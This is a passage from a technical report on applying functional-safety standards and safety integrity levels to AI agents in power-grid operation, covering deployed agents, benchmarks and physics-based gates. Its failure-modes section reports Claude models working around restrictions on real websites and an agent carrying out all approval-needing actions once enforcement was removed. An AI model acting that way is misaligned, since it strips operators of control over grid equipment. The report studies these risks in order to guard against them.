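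The SIL is fairly sensitive to this assumption. If the boiler operator failed one time in five instead of one in ten, the trip would need a PFD of 0.001, the strict end of SIL 2, and any higher failure rate would require SIL 3. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight simulation, students with a computer aid failed to respond to 41% of the events the aid missed. Students are a poor guide to power-station staff, but a failure rate of 0.41 would require a PFD of about 0.0005, well into SIL 3. A company that introduced an AI agent and kept its old failure rate for the operator would be assuming that the agent had not made the operator less watchful.

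IEC 61511 also limits how much risk reduction engineers may claim for an ordinary control system, meaning one not designed and assessed as a safety system. They may claim a factor of ten at most, however well the system has performed. When they estimate how often such a system causes a hazard itself, they may not assume fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. Staff change ordinary control systems often and test them less strictly than safety systems, so a good record may not last. An AI agent that adjusted the boiler's output would fall under the same limits unless its developers built and assessed it as a safety system.

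Multiplying the failure probabilities of the operator and the trip is valid only if the two fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the trip share a water-level sensor that accounts for half of the trip's PFD of 0.002. The sensor then fails with a probability of 0.001, which disables both the alarm and the trip. The rest of the trip also fails with a probability of 0.001, but the operator still has a nine-in-ten chance of saving the boiler in that case, so this adds only 0.0001. The combined probability is 0.0011, compared with 0.0002 from simple multiplication, and the boiler would burst more than five times as often as the company tolerates.

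The same error is easy to make with an alarm that runs on the control system. If that system caused the hazard, it may also have stopped sending alarms, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003. An operator who learns about the boiler only through an AI agent also can't count as independent of that agent.

### Failures that wear out and failures that engineers design in

Engineers can estimate from records how often hardware wears out. Many of these random failures stay hidden until someone tests the device or needs it. If a trip valve seizes unnoticed 0.004 times a year on average and staff test it every year, the chance that it has seized rises from zero just after a test to 0.004 just before the next one. The average is 0.002, which would meet the SIL 2 target in the boiler example if nothing else in the trip could fail. If staff tested the valve every six years, the average would be 0.012, which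 falls in the SIL 1 range.

A second valve helps greatly if the two fail independently, because the chance that both are seized would then average about 0.000005. But valves of the same make in the same steam tend to seize for the same reasons. If just 5% of failures affect both valves at once, that chance rises to about 0.0001, almost entirely because of these shared causes.

Software fails because of a mistake in the specification, the code or the way people use it, not because it wears out, and it will fail again whenever the same conditions return. IEC 61508 classifies this as a systematic failure, which has a definite cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures can remove. A second computer running the same program gives no protection, because it has the same mistake. The shared limit on voltage dips in South Australia's wind turbines caused a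 failure of this kind.

IEC 61508 grades software mainly by how people developed it, because nobody can look up a failure rate for an undiscovered mistake. Tables in the standard list techniques and how strongly it recommends each one at each level. Developers have to trace every safety requirement through the design to a test and back, follow coding rules, and submit the work to independent assessment. At higher levels they may have to test every condition inside a decision, while at lower levels testing each branch of the program can be enough. The software then gets a systematic capability rating from 1 to 4, and the weakest device in a safety function limits the SIL of the whole function.

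Critics find it circular that a system can be rated SIL 3 because its developers followed the process for SIL 3. A careful process makes mistakes less likely but does not measure how many remain. It does at least give an assessor specific things to inspect, such as requirements and lines of code, and there is much less of this kind to inspect in a trained neural network.

### What testing can show

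Engineers could instead treat the software as a black box and count its failures. If its probability of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is below *p*, they need enough trials without a failure to bring that chance down to 5%.

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3 / *p*

Supporting a PFD of 0.002 takes 1,500 trials without a failure, and supporting 0.0002 takes 15,000. If the software fails once, the number needed for 0.002 rises to about 2,400. Testers can't fix the fault and still count the earlier trials, because those tested a different program. Testing is even harder for software that runs continuously. The upper limit for SIL 3 is one dangerous failure in ten million hours, and to support it, a single copy would have to run for about 3,400 years without a dangerous failure.

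These trials accumulate very slowly in real use. A boiler that loses its water once in ten years would take 15,000 years to produce 1,500 cases, so nearly all of them have to come from a simulator or a test rig. The trials count only if they resemble the situations the software will meet in service. ISO and IEC state this assumption in TR 5469, a technical report that India has adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report recommends including more cases of rare but severe events, in proportion to their risk rather than their frequency. Testers also have to validate the simulator against physical tests.

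Even a very large number of trials can miss a failure if the model omits its cause. AEMO could have run 15,000 simulations of the South Australian grid without a failure, because its models did not contain the turbines' counters. Trials can also be less independent than they look. Testers who repeat one short circuit 1,500 times, moving it slightly each time, may learn little more than they did from the first few runs. Random trials also provide little evidence of how the software would perform against an attacker, who would search for the inputs on which it fails.

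Testers can list the inputs to a network that decides when to trip one boiler, such as water level, pressure and steam flow, but they have no comparable list for an AI agent that reads procedures, messages and study results. They would have to decide which situations are typical before they could sample them, and the agent's own actions would change which situations came up. They would also have to restart the count with each new version of the underlying model, unless someone could show that the change did not matter.

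### What the standards say about AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI in a single row of its software architecture table. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, summarises the row as advising against AI above SIL 1 and making no recommendation either way at SIL 1. The row is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it covers a narrower technique than the summary suggests, and it is very unlikely to have been written with language models in mind. Where the row marks the technique "not recommended", a developer may still use it after documenting the reasons and getting the assessor's agreement. According to TR 5469, the row is under review.

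TR 5469 gives a much fuller treatment, although it is guidance and sets no requirements. It sorts AI into classes by how well engineers can assess it. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review using existing safety standards, such as a simple linear model whose parameters an engineer chose. For Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that fill the gap. For Class III, no known methods would reduce the risk enough. One system can contain parts in different classes. The code libraries beneath a neural network may be in Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

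The other half of the scheme is the AI's role. The power-station examples in the table do not come from TR 5469.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions | A neural network decides when to trip the boiler |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A network checks the trip's sensors for faults |
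| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that decides automatically | An AI tool writes the trip logic |
| B2 | Helps to develop a safety function that does not decide automatically | An AI tool designs a warning display |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | An agent changes the boiler's output, and so how often the trip must act |
| D | Stays outside and cannot affect it | An agent drafts reports on an isolated computer |

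At levels A to C, Class III AI has no accepted route to approval, and any AI must finish learning before it goes into service. At level D, engineers have separated the AI from the safety function, so they can apply existing methods whatever its class, and it may even keep learning in service. An agent built on a large language model would probably be in Class III today, so a company's options for using it would depend almost entirely on how convincingly the company could show that the agent was at level D. This would be difficult if the agent had any control over the plant's output, since the output affects how often the trip has to act.

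ISO and IEC are turning this guidance into requirements in the TS 22440 series. According to DIN's German project listing, *Artificial intelligence*, the first part sets requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and for AI as a development tool. Engineers are to use it alongside existing safety standards. The third part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* gives examples of application. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

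IEC 61508 is also being revised. The final vote on a third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. In a draft that BSI, Britain's standards body, published under the same title, the general part of the standard applies to Class I software and, in combination with TS 22440, to Class II. The draft does not extend this to Class III software, although a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs it. A vendor could therefore sell a SIL 3 computer running a neural network that itself has no SIL. The wording may have changed since the draft. If it has not, and TS 22440 is late, the new edition will cover Class II software only in combination with an unfinished document.

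### Can a learned component carry a SIL?

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that railways do not currently use AI for tasks such as detecting an obstacle on the track, where lives are at stake and the required safety integrity level (SIL) is high. At its strictest, SIL 4 allows about one dangerous failure in 100,000 years, and existing standards give an assessor no adequate way to judge whether an AI system achieves this.

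The first difficulty is writing a complete specification. An engineer can ask a network to detect every pedestrian, but TR 5469 points out how hard it is to define every form a pedestrian may take, including someone in a wheelchair. Without a complete requirement, engineers have nothing to trace through design and testing. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, describes a gap between the methods people use to build AI and those that safety standards recommend. Safety arguments have traditionally relied on proving that a system behaves deterministically and always safely. The IET wants other kinds of safety argument to fill the gap, so it does not treat the problem as permanent.

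History gives some support to that view. Until the 1980s, engineers built safety logic from electromechanical relays, and many doubted that programmable controllers could replace them. According to Lundteigen, they found software harder to understand and verify, and feared that faults could stay hidden for years and that easy modification would introduce new ones. Software engineers also had no agreed method for safety-critical work. IEC 61508 grew out of efforts to answer these doubts, and programmable safety systems are now common. But engineers could always read a controller's program and follow its logic, whereas they can learn very little from reading the weights of a large neural network. Better tools for interpreting neural networks might change this.

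Some grid tasks would be easier to certify than recognising pedestrians. The physics of two generators falling out of step is known, so an engineer can state exactly what the software should detect. According to TR 5469, AI is easier to reconcile with safety requirements where a well-understood scientific relationship connects the inputs to the output. That helps a small network with one job, such as the one that detects secondary arcs in a commercial relay, much more than it helps a general-purpose agent.

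The alternative is to leave the AI without a SIL and put a conventional safety function above it. TR 5469 describes a non-AI function that determines the acceptable range of outputs for a given input and keeps the AI's output within it. If the limits are too tight, the AI does little more than copy the limiter, and the company gains little by installing it. Equipment with inertia also needs a limiter that acts early. In a boiler, for example, fast-rising pressure may overshoot the limit even after the controls have reversed.

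*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a version for cars, which have their own grades from A to D under ISO 26262. It pairs an AI component responsible for a grade D function with a simpler monitor that engineers can verify to a lower grade, such as B. When the monitor detects a failure, it puts the car into a safe state. The proposed grades look optimistic, because ISO 26262 lets engineers split a grade D requirement only if the parts together still satisfy it, as two independent grade B requirements do. A grade B monitor would therefore be enough only if the AI also met grade B. Otherwise, the monitor would have to meet grade D alone.

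Under this arrangement, the AI can also do harm by making the safety function necessary too often. Suppose an agent runs the boiler more aggressively, so that low water occurs once in two years instead of once in ten. With the same operator and the same SIL 2 trip, the boiler bursts 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0001 times a year, five times the tolerable frequency. The trip still meets its SIL, but the company would have to limit how often the agent causes a hazard or install a better trip.

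Even so, this second approach seems much more promising for AI agents. Engineers would have to verify a small, fixed function, which they know how to do, and make a modest claim about the agent. The main requirement is that the function can always reach a safe state. A boiler has one because the trip can cut off the fuel, and a car can usually stop. A grid as a whole has no equivalent, because disconnecting equipment can make a disturbance worse, as it did in Spain. Any gate between an agent and grid equipment would have the same problem whenever refusing an action was also dangerous.

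### How far SILs apply to grids

The method fits parts of a power station well. When a generator loses its connection to the grid, steam can speed the turbine up until blades break off. An overspeed trip prevents this by shutting the steam valves. Boiler trips, like the one in the example, prevent explosions. These functions protect people nearby, have a clear safe state, and may carry SILs. If an AI agent sent output targets to such a station, these functions could override them.

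Engineers judge line protection by different measures, namely its dependability, its security against false trips, and its redundancy. NESO's 99% target for tripping the right breakers corresponds roughly to a probability of failure on demand of 0.01, on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. That reliability would be unimpressive for a chemical plant function that protects lives, but the grid has back-up protection if the main protection fails.

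The conversion leaves out false trips. In a process plant, a trip without cause is usually a safe failure, costly but harmless, and does not count towards the PFD. On a grid, it may start a cascade. Suppose one relay misses 1% of faults and trips falsely on 0.1% of harmless disturbances. With two independent relays, either of which can open the breaker, missed faults fall to 0.01% but false trips double to 0.2%. With three relays, any two of which must agree, the figures are about 0.03% and 0.0003%. The pair has the lower PFD, but most grid engineers would probably prefer the three. Engineers could also define a false trip as a dangerous failure, but the relay would then need two conflicting targets.

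Loss of supply fits the method less well than injury. The BSI draft of the standard mainly concerns harm to people and the environment, though engineers may also use it where a failure would have serious economic consequences. A long blackout can kill, for example through failed medical equipment or heating, but the number of deaths depends on the weather, the duration and how well hospitals have prepared. To give British load shedding a SIL, someone would have to decide how often a total collapse is tolerable. Suppose they chose once in 1,000 years. Load shedding has operated once in more than ten years, which suggests a demand of very roughly 0.1 a year, and so a required PFD of 0.01. But a single probability of failure does not describe load shedding well. Unlike a boiler trip, which either cuts off the fuel or does not, load shedding consists of many relays and can fall short without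 failing completely, as it did in 2019.

Remedial action schemes are closer to the process-industry model, but the North American standard does not assign them a safety integrity level. Its rules on single faulty components are a pass-or-fail test of a scheme's design and don't require a probability estimate.

A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor to the valve or breaker, and the BSI draft assigns no final SIL to a part of one. Calling an AI agent "SIL 2" would therefore mean nothing unless the function were named. An agent that can switch lines, change generators' output and disconnect customers could contribute to several hazards, and its owner would need to analyze each one separately because each has its own tolerable frequency and safeguards. A company that wanted to keep agents away from functions above a certain SIL would first have to grade its grid functions,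 and it would find few existing grades for line protection and load shedding.

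## What AI agents do in grid operation today

Most of the AI agents that grid organisations have described in public handle requests, alarms and studies, while people still give the orders. The harm a mistake could do depends largely on the agent's access. With read-only access, an agent can look up data and run studies on a copy of the grid model. With draft access, it can also prepare a plan or an order, which has no effect until a person releases it. With execute access, it can send the command itself. But a read-only agent that leaves a problem out of a report may affect a decision as much as one that drafts the order.

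### Outage reviews in California

The best-documented agents in daily use review planned outages at CAISO, California's system operator, which built them with OATI. CAISO is also the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, where it oversees 40 transmission operators, according to its *Key Statistics* (2026). Before a company takes a line or generator out of service for maintenance, someone has to check that the grid can do without it. Khuhro, an OATI executive, reports more than 700 new outage requests a day. Analysts spend about 40 hours reviewing each day's outages, or roughly three and a half minutes per request.

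Every night, one agent compares more than 500 next-day requests with past outages in under eight minutes and flags anomalies before the reviewers start work. Other agents answer questions about operating procedures, with citations, and monitor critical outages as conditions change. OATI calls some of these agents autonomous because an event can start them without a person asking, but they produce only analysis, alerts and advice. The reviewers see the evidence for each recommendation and make the decision.

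CAISO's staff tested four agents one at a time in 2025. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* explains that they did this because AI systems tend to hallucinate, or produce false statements that look right. Khuhro reports how much time the agents save but not how many problems they miss. At a 2026 conference panel he describes, someone asked about missed events, and the panel recommended comparing the agents' output with classical methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. People can catch what an agent misses only if they still properly review the requests it didn't flag.

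### Laboratories and European trials

PNNL presented the same panel with a design for agents that would fetch grid data through a standard vocabulary, call conventional power-flow programs and check their own recommendations with contingency analysis. EPRI runs a collaboration in which utilities and vendors demonstrate control-room tools while preserving manual control. It is also exploring models that run on a utility's own computers, so that operational data stays there.

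Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes a research assistant made up of several agents. One schedules generation, and another uses weather forecasts to simulate a hurricane and find where equipment could fail. Researchers tried GridMind on standard grid models with several language models and found its results consistently correct, but Argonne doesn't report a score or how many cases they tried. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly NREL, is developing eGridGPT, whose alarm tool runs on the utility's premises. Choi lists obstacles to wider use, including confidentiality agreements that keep grid data out of AI training and extreme events that the training never covered.

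It is less clear who approves what in the research systems. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, compared published descriptions of grid assistants. They found that people check eGridGPT's results, but they found no mandatory approval before it executes anything. For GridMind, they found no mention of human approval. Either system may have an unpublished approval step, and neither appears to be connected to live controls. Their own assistant works on a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid, a simulated copy that uses real measurements, and an operator must approve any action that changes something.

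In Europe, *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes agents that run grid studies at RTE, the French system operator. *Enline* (2026), a case study from the industry association Eurelectric, describes an agent for utility control rooms that chooses and runs studies, then recommends actions to an operator. The agent first runs alongside operators in shadow operation, then moves to an assisted pilot and a commercial rollout. Eurelectric reports that operators accept 70 to 85% of the recommendations, but it doesn't name a utility or explain how the rate was measured. If the figure is right, operators are at least reading the recommendations, but it doesn't show that they reject the wrong ones.

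None of these organisations uses the three access levels, so the classification in the table is approximate.

| System | Task | Access | Who approves | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISO's outage agents | Review outage requests, flag problems | Read only | Outage reviewers | Daily use |
| TenneT's GridOptions | Suggests plans for overloaded lines | Draft | Control-room operator, who also does the switching | In use |
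| Enline's agent | Runs studies, recommends actions | Draft | Control-room operator | Staged rollout |
| RTE's agents | Run grid studies | Simulation tools | Not described | In development |
| EPRI's collaboration | Tools for alarms, reports and advice | Read only or draft | Operator | Demonstrations |
| PNNL's design | Finds and checks remedies | Draft | Operator | Research |
| GridMind | Schedules generation, studies failures | Test grids only | No approval step reported | Research |
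| eGridGPT | Interprets alarms | Read only | People check results | Research |
| Greek digital twin | Runs studies, proposes actions | Execute, in simulation | Operator, for actions that change something | Research |

More such tools are likely. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

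### Can any agent operate equipment alone?

None of these accounts describes an agent that can operate transmission equipment without a person's approval, but one could well exist that the search missed. The search consisted of six queries in English, none aimed specifically at execute access, and covered no Chinese sources, vendor manuals or regulatory filings.

Regulators may not know how utilities use AI either. In September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses because the extent of those uses was unclear, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, plans to have agents carry out multi-step processes autonomously but has declined to say which ones. The project it announced concerns forecasting and finance, so these processes seem unlikely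 to include switching.

The answer also depends on what counts as an "agent". A small neural network in a commercial relay already helps decide when to reconnect a line, and nobody approves each reconnection. It isn't an agent, because it has one fixed job and can't choose its own steps, but a rule about "AI" in general would cover it.

### From an alarm to an order

In PNNL's design, an agent follows the steps an experienced operator would take. Suppose one line trips, a second line with a limit of 500 megawatts is left carrying 540, and an alarm sounds. The agent first reads the alarm and the latest state estimate to check that the overload is real and not an error from a faulty meter.

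It then calls a power-flow program to find out which power stations affect the line. Suppose 40% of any extra output from station A would cross the line, but only 10% of any from station B. Each megawatt of production that moves from A to B then takes 0.3 megawatts off the line. To bring the flow down to 490 megawatts, the agent has to move

(540 − 490) / (0.4 − 0.1) ≈ 167 MW

Because the percentages are approximations, the agent rounds this up to 170 megawatts and runs the power flow again with the new outputs. It also repeats the contingency analysis to check whether a different failure would now overload other equipment. If B's power costs $25 more per megawatt-hour than A's, the change costs 170 × 25 = $4,250 an hour.

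The explanation should tell the operator what the flow is before and after the change, why these two stations were chosen, what the change costs, and when the measurements were taken. The operator checks it and orders the change. If each station can move by 10 megawatts a minute, the full change takes 17 minutes, and the operator needs to know whether the line can withstand the overload for that long. With read-only access, the agent stops after giving the explanation. With draft access, it also fills in the order, and with execute access it sends the order.

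A mistake can enter at any step. If the agent swapped A and B in the order, the flow would rise by 51 megawatts to 591, or 118% of the limit. A power-flow run on the order exactly as written would reveal that mistake, but not a wrong measurement at the start, because all the later calculations would use it.

### How well agents do in tests

A power-flow program sometimes finds no solution, which can be a sign of voltage collapse. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven language models could repair such cases on two standard test grids, with 46 cases on each. The agents had at most ten moves and 40 minutes. Each move changed one generator's voltage setting, one transformer's tap position or one capacitor or reactor by one step.

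On the smaller grid, which has 89 connection points, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.6% of the 46 cases when it had to list all its moves at once. As an agent that could try each move in the simulator first, it solved all of them. Claude Opus 5 improved from 47.8% to 100%. DeepSeek V3.2 improved from 30.4% to 63.0%, but fell to 15.2% when the researchers divided the work among three agents with separate roles. It often failed to return its chosen move in the required format. GPT-5.6 Sol's single agent took a median of 92.5 seconds per case, which is fast enough for an operator planning a correction but far too slow to do a relay's job.

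A perfect score on this test is less impressive than it sounds. A solution counted as a success if the calculation converged, generators stayed within their limits and every customer still had supply, even if voltages were outside the normal range. Mansutti and colleagues also kept only cases that ten moves or fewer could repair, and operators in a real control room have no such guarantee. One of the agents' tools tried up to 12 possible moves and ranked them by how much they helped. The study compared the agents with a chatbot, so we don't know how well a simple script that always took the top-ranked move would have done.

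Each case also ran only once. By the formula for failure-free trials, 46 successes in 46 runs support a failure probability below about 6%, which is within the SIL 1 range. Even this bound assumes that the cases are typical of those the agent would meet in service.

Agents did much worse on a search problem. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) asked them to find the 20 most dangerous of 1,035 pairs of equipment failures on a small test grid, in eight versions with different loads and generation. An agent could check only 80 pairs. GPT-5.5 found 30% of the worst 20 on average, or six pairs. A script that checked the pairs with the most heavily loaded equipment found 52%, and random choice found 8%. GPT-5.5 could have called the ranking tool that the script used. The agents could also redispatch generation to reduce the danger, but none of the language models tried. The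 test covered overloads and loss of connection but not voltage.

Other tests had results in between. The agent in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) repaired 17 of 39 contingency cases and roughly halved the total violations. On the Greek digital twin, the main model completed 93.7% of its runs over 118 tasks. *PowerBench* (2026) reports that models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled with questions about several. Many of the failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed, so access to more data would not have prevented them.

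The type of task may explain much of this spread. Agents seem to do best when a simulator shows them after each move whether it helped, and worse when they have to decide what is worth checking. The tests also used different models, and developers have released stronger ones since.

*Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) describes a more worrying mistake. Four agents handled three planning tasks well overall, but one, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed every failure that left the grid with no workable power flow, which an engineer would treat as a possible blackout. In one of the tasks, agents also ranked cost above feasibility only because the prompt listed cost first. This seems to violate the tracking condition for meaningful human control, since the order of words in a prompt is not a reason to prefer a cheap plan to a workable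 one.

### Stormbreaker

The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduces Stormbreaker, which tests language models and agents in power systems and operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The department's cybersecurity office developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The department wants to learn how well agents can help defend these systems and how attackers might use agents.

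Stormbreaker's first method, configuration transfer, changes parts of the set-up, such as the instructions, prompt, tools or environment, and measures the effect. For example, a tester could put feasibility before cost in the prompt and see whether the ranking changed. *RestoreBench* made this kind of comparison by running each model in three arrangements. DeepSeek scored between 15% and 63% depending on the arrangement, which suggests that a utility can't rely on a vendor's test result unless the vendor used the same set-up.

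The second method, limit discovery, makes a scenario harder until the model fails. In the overloaded line example, a tester might remove some measurements, then trip a second line, then shorten the time available. The point of failure could help a company decide where to stop relying on the agent. But an agent that copes without ten measurements might fail without two others, so a single series of tests can't establish a safe limit. The department's July 2026 announcement includes no results.

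### How agents fail

According to PNNL, language models sometimes invent data types that aren't in the standard grid vocabulary, or answer in the wrong query language. Ordinary software can often catch these mistakes because the query fails. An invented power flow is harder to spot. Rojas and colleagues note that a model's correct and incorrect numbers read equally confidently, so an operator can't tell them apart without running the calculation again. They would allow an agent to report a number only if it came from a trusted tool and passed a check, and GridMind follows a similar rule. Such rules address invented results but not correct calculations on outdated data, which PNNL also warns about.

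Wrong tool calls matter more as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete ten independent steps without a mistake only about 90% of the time. It may notice and correct some mistakes, but *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) warns that errors can also accumulate and that some actions are irreversible. Some failures only stop the work, as when DeepSeek returned no usable move. On a grid, stopping can still do harm if an operator is waiting for a plan while a line overheats.

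Agents may also do things that nobody asked for. The AI company Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including US government sites, and in most cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but a similar workaround in a control room could open a breaker. Telling an agent to ask first may not be enough. When researchers removed the layer that enforced approval, the model on the Greek digital twin carried out every action that needed approval.

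Poor records make all these failures harder to correct. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert says that most utilities would be unable to trace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons afterwards. For the overloaded line, an investigator would need the measurements the agent used, the model version, its instructions, each tool call and its result, and what the operator saw before approving. Asking the agent again afterwards would not replace these records, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. After the Spanish blackout, missing recordings hampered investigators even though the relays they were examining follow known settings.

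### Agents outside the control room

Software outside the control room can also affect large amounts of power. Emerald AI, for example, sells software that coordinates how data centres respond when a utility asks them to use less electricity. It turns the request into targets for computing work, cooling, batteries and back-up generators. The company's head of product told Utility Dive that the software does not directly control utility or data-centre operations and that utilities keep full authority over dispatch. Under terms agreed in advance, the utility sets the largest reduction it may request, the minimum notice, and how often and for how long it may ask for one, while the data centre sets a floor to protect critical work. People control the software through these settings and do not have to approve each adjustment.

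In an early EPRI trial in Arizona, a data centre cut its energy use by 25% over three hours, according to Utility Dive.

Rojas and colleagues built an agent that schedules electric vehicle charging by calling a conventional optimisation program. In a test on charging data, not a working fleet, the agent matched the best possible schedule, while a language model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much of the drivers' demand unmet. The optimiser did the arithmetic, so the result is stronger evidence for the combination than for the language model.

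This software can affect the grid without access to a transmission breaker. Utility Dive cites a forecast that US data centres will draw 66 gigawatts in 2027. If a tenth of that demand fell by 25% at the same moment, the drop would be 1,650 megawatts, more than the 1,481 megawatts of generation that Britain lost in the first stage of its 2019 blackout. The main US grids are much larger than Britain's and the data centres are spread across them, so the effect on frequency would be smaller, but the drop could still overload lines or raise the voltage near a cluster of data centres. Limits agreed separately with each data centre would not prevent this unless someone also added up the changes they might all make at once.

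## Checks between an agent and the grid

Some researchers put a gate between an AI agent and the equipment. The agent proposes an action, such as moving 170 megawatts of output from one power station to another, in a fixed format. A physics model of the grid predicts the result, and the gate then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person. The agent cannot bypass the gate because it has no direct connection to the controls. If the agent tried to relieve an overload but swapped the two stations by mistake, the model would predict a worse overload, and the gate would block the action however convincing the agent's explanation was.

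Few grid agents have a fixed physical check that their actions must pass before release. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) lists four earlier agents that can execute actions, at least in simulation. Three had no reported check of this kind, and the fourth tested its actions in a sandbox.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

The idea is older than language models. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls it "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting a list. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but not that a fast one is. They can still use the fast one if a simple checker stops it from adding, changing or deleting items and confirms that the result is in order. If the fast program fails or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead. The proof that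 the final result is correct does not depend on how the fast program works, so it would hold even if a person did the sorting in its place.

A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. In the Simplex architecture that Sha describes, the checker therefore tests only whether the system would remain stable after the command, and rejects the command if it might not. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has complex flight-control software for normal use and a secondary controller based on the older, simpler control laws of the 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

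*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applied the same design to a simulated microgrid, a small local grid that can run by itself. A neural network controlled the voltage of a solar inverter, with a conventional controller as the fallback. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 volts, so the upper limit was 494.4. Every 3.2 milliseconds, a decision module calculated whether the network's next command could lead to a state from which the fallback could not recover. To test the module, the researchers replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the fallback took over at 492.1 volts, about three time steps before the voltage would have passed the limit. In normal running, the network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds, compared with 102.3 for the fallback.

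*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex for systems built on foundation models, such as large language models. But Simplex needs a fallback that engineers have shown to be safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one for aircraft, the preset roll-and-pull manoeuvre used in automatic ground-collision avoidance. An agent that plans switching or changes in generation usually has no comparable fallback, so when the gate blocks a plan, nothing happens until a person takes over.

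### Checking permission

Some gates check only whether an action is allowed, without predicting its effect. On the Greek digital twin, three of the agent's nine tools needed an operator's approval. Each approval worked once, for one tool with one set of inputs, and expired after five minutes by default. Mylonas and colleagues ran 1,416 tests with four language models, and no action went ahead without the approval it needed. The check added 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

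In three runs of the main model, the agent proposed to simulate the loss of one line when the request had named two. The proposals were correctly formatted, so the gate held them for approval unchanged. The test program stood in for the operator and approved proposals automatically. The study is therefore good evidence that the gate waits for approval, but it did not test whether a person would notice a mistake. The three restricted tools ran a simulation and two forecasts, so even an unapproved action would not have switched any equipment on the real grid.

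### TwinGridShield

TwinGridShield checks the physical result as well. The agent can propose only four kinds of action: changing a generator's output, opening a line or transformer, disconnecting some customers, or doing nothing. The gate first checks the format, for example that the line exists and the number is in range. It then applies the action to a copy of the current grid state and runs a DC power flow. This simplified calculation ignores voltage and reactive power and treats the flow on a line as proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its ends:

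Flow = line constant × (angle at one end − angle at the other)

The program finds the voltage angles at which the power entering and leaving every point balances, then calculates the flows from those angles. An action counts as safe if the grid stays in one piece, every line and generator stays within its limits, and the disconnected demand stays within set amounts, with a separate limit for critical customers. If any of these tests fails, the gate blocks the action, lists the limits that the action would have broken, and refers the case to a person or to a separately certified controller.

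Rafy proves that no released action can take the grid outside the safe set if every command passes through the gate, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the model predicts the result exactly. A company can enforce the first two conditions with access controls, but no model predicts a real grid exactly.

The test grid had 14 connection points, five generators and 20 lines and transformers. A program that proposed actions at random stood in for a language model. Half of the 1,000 trials represented an agent that someone had misled, and in those trials the program proposed 421 unsafe actions. A check of only the format let all 421 through, and a filter that searched the text for signs of manipulation let 210 through. TwinGridShield let none through (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.76% of trials) and blocked no safe actions. It usually took less than half a millisecond.

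Rafy used the same model, data and limits to run the gate and to decide which actions were unsafe, so the zero shows only that the program follows its own rule, as the paper acknowledges. A second experiment is more informative because the true grid differed from the gate's model. When the load at each point was up to 20% higher or lower than measured, the gate accepted 5.63% of the unsafe actions. When the true ratings of the lines were 5%, 10% and 20% below those in the model, it accepted 10.24%, 16.85% and 30.09%. The rating errors had a larger effect because they all pushed the gate towards accepting actions, while the load errors partly cancelled out.

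For example, if the model lists a line at 500 megawatts but the line can carry only 400, an action that would leave it carrying 450 passes the test and overloads the line by 12.5%. A 20% error on every line at once is unlikely, but a similar error on one line mattered in the 2003 blackout, when FirstEnergy's neighbours used an emergency rating 18% below FirstEnergy's own for the line whose loss began the cascade. The regulator NERC warned in its announcement *ERO Enterprise Releases Facility Ratings Best Practices Report* (2022) that wrong ratings can lead to widespread outages and fires.

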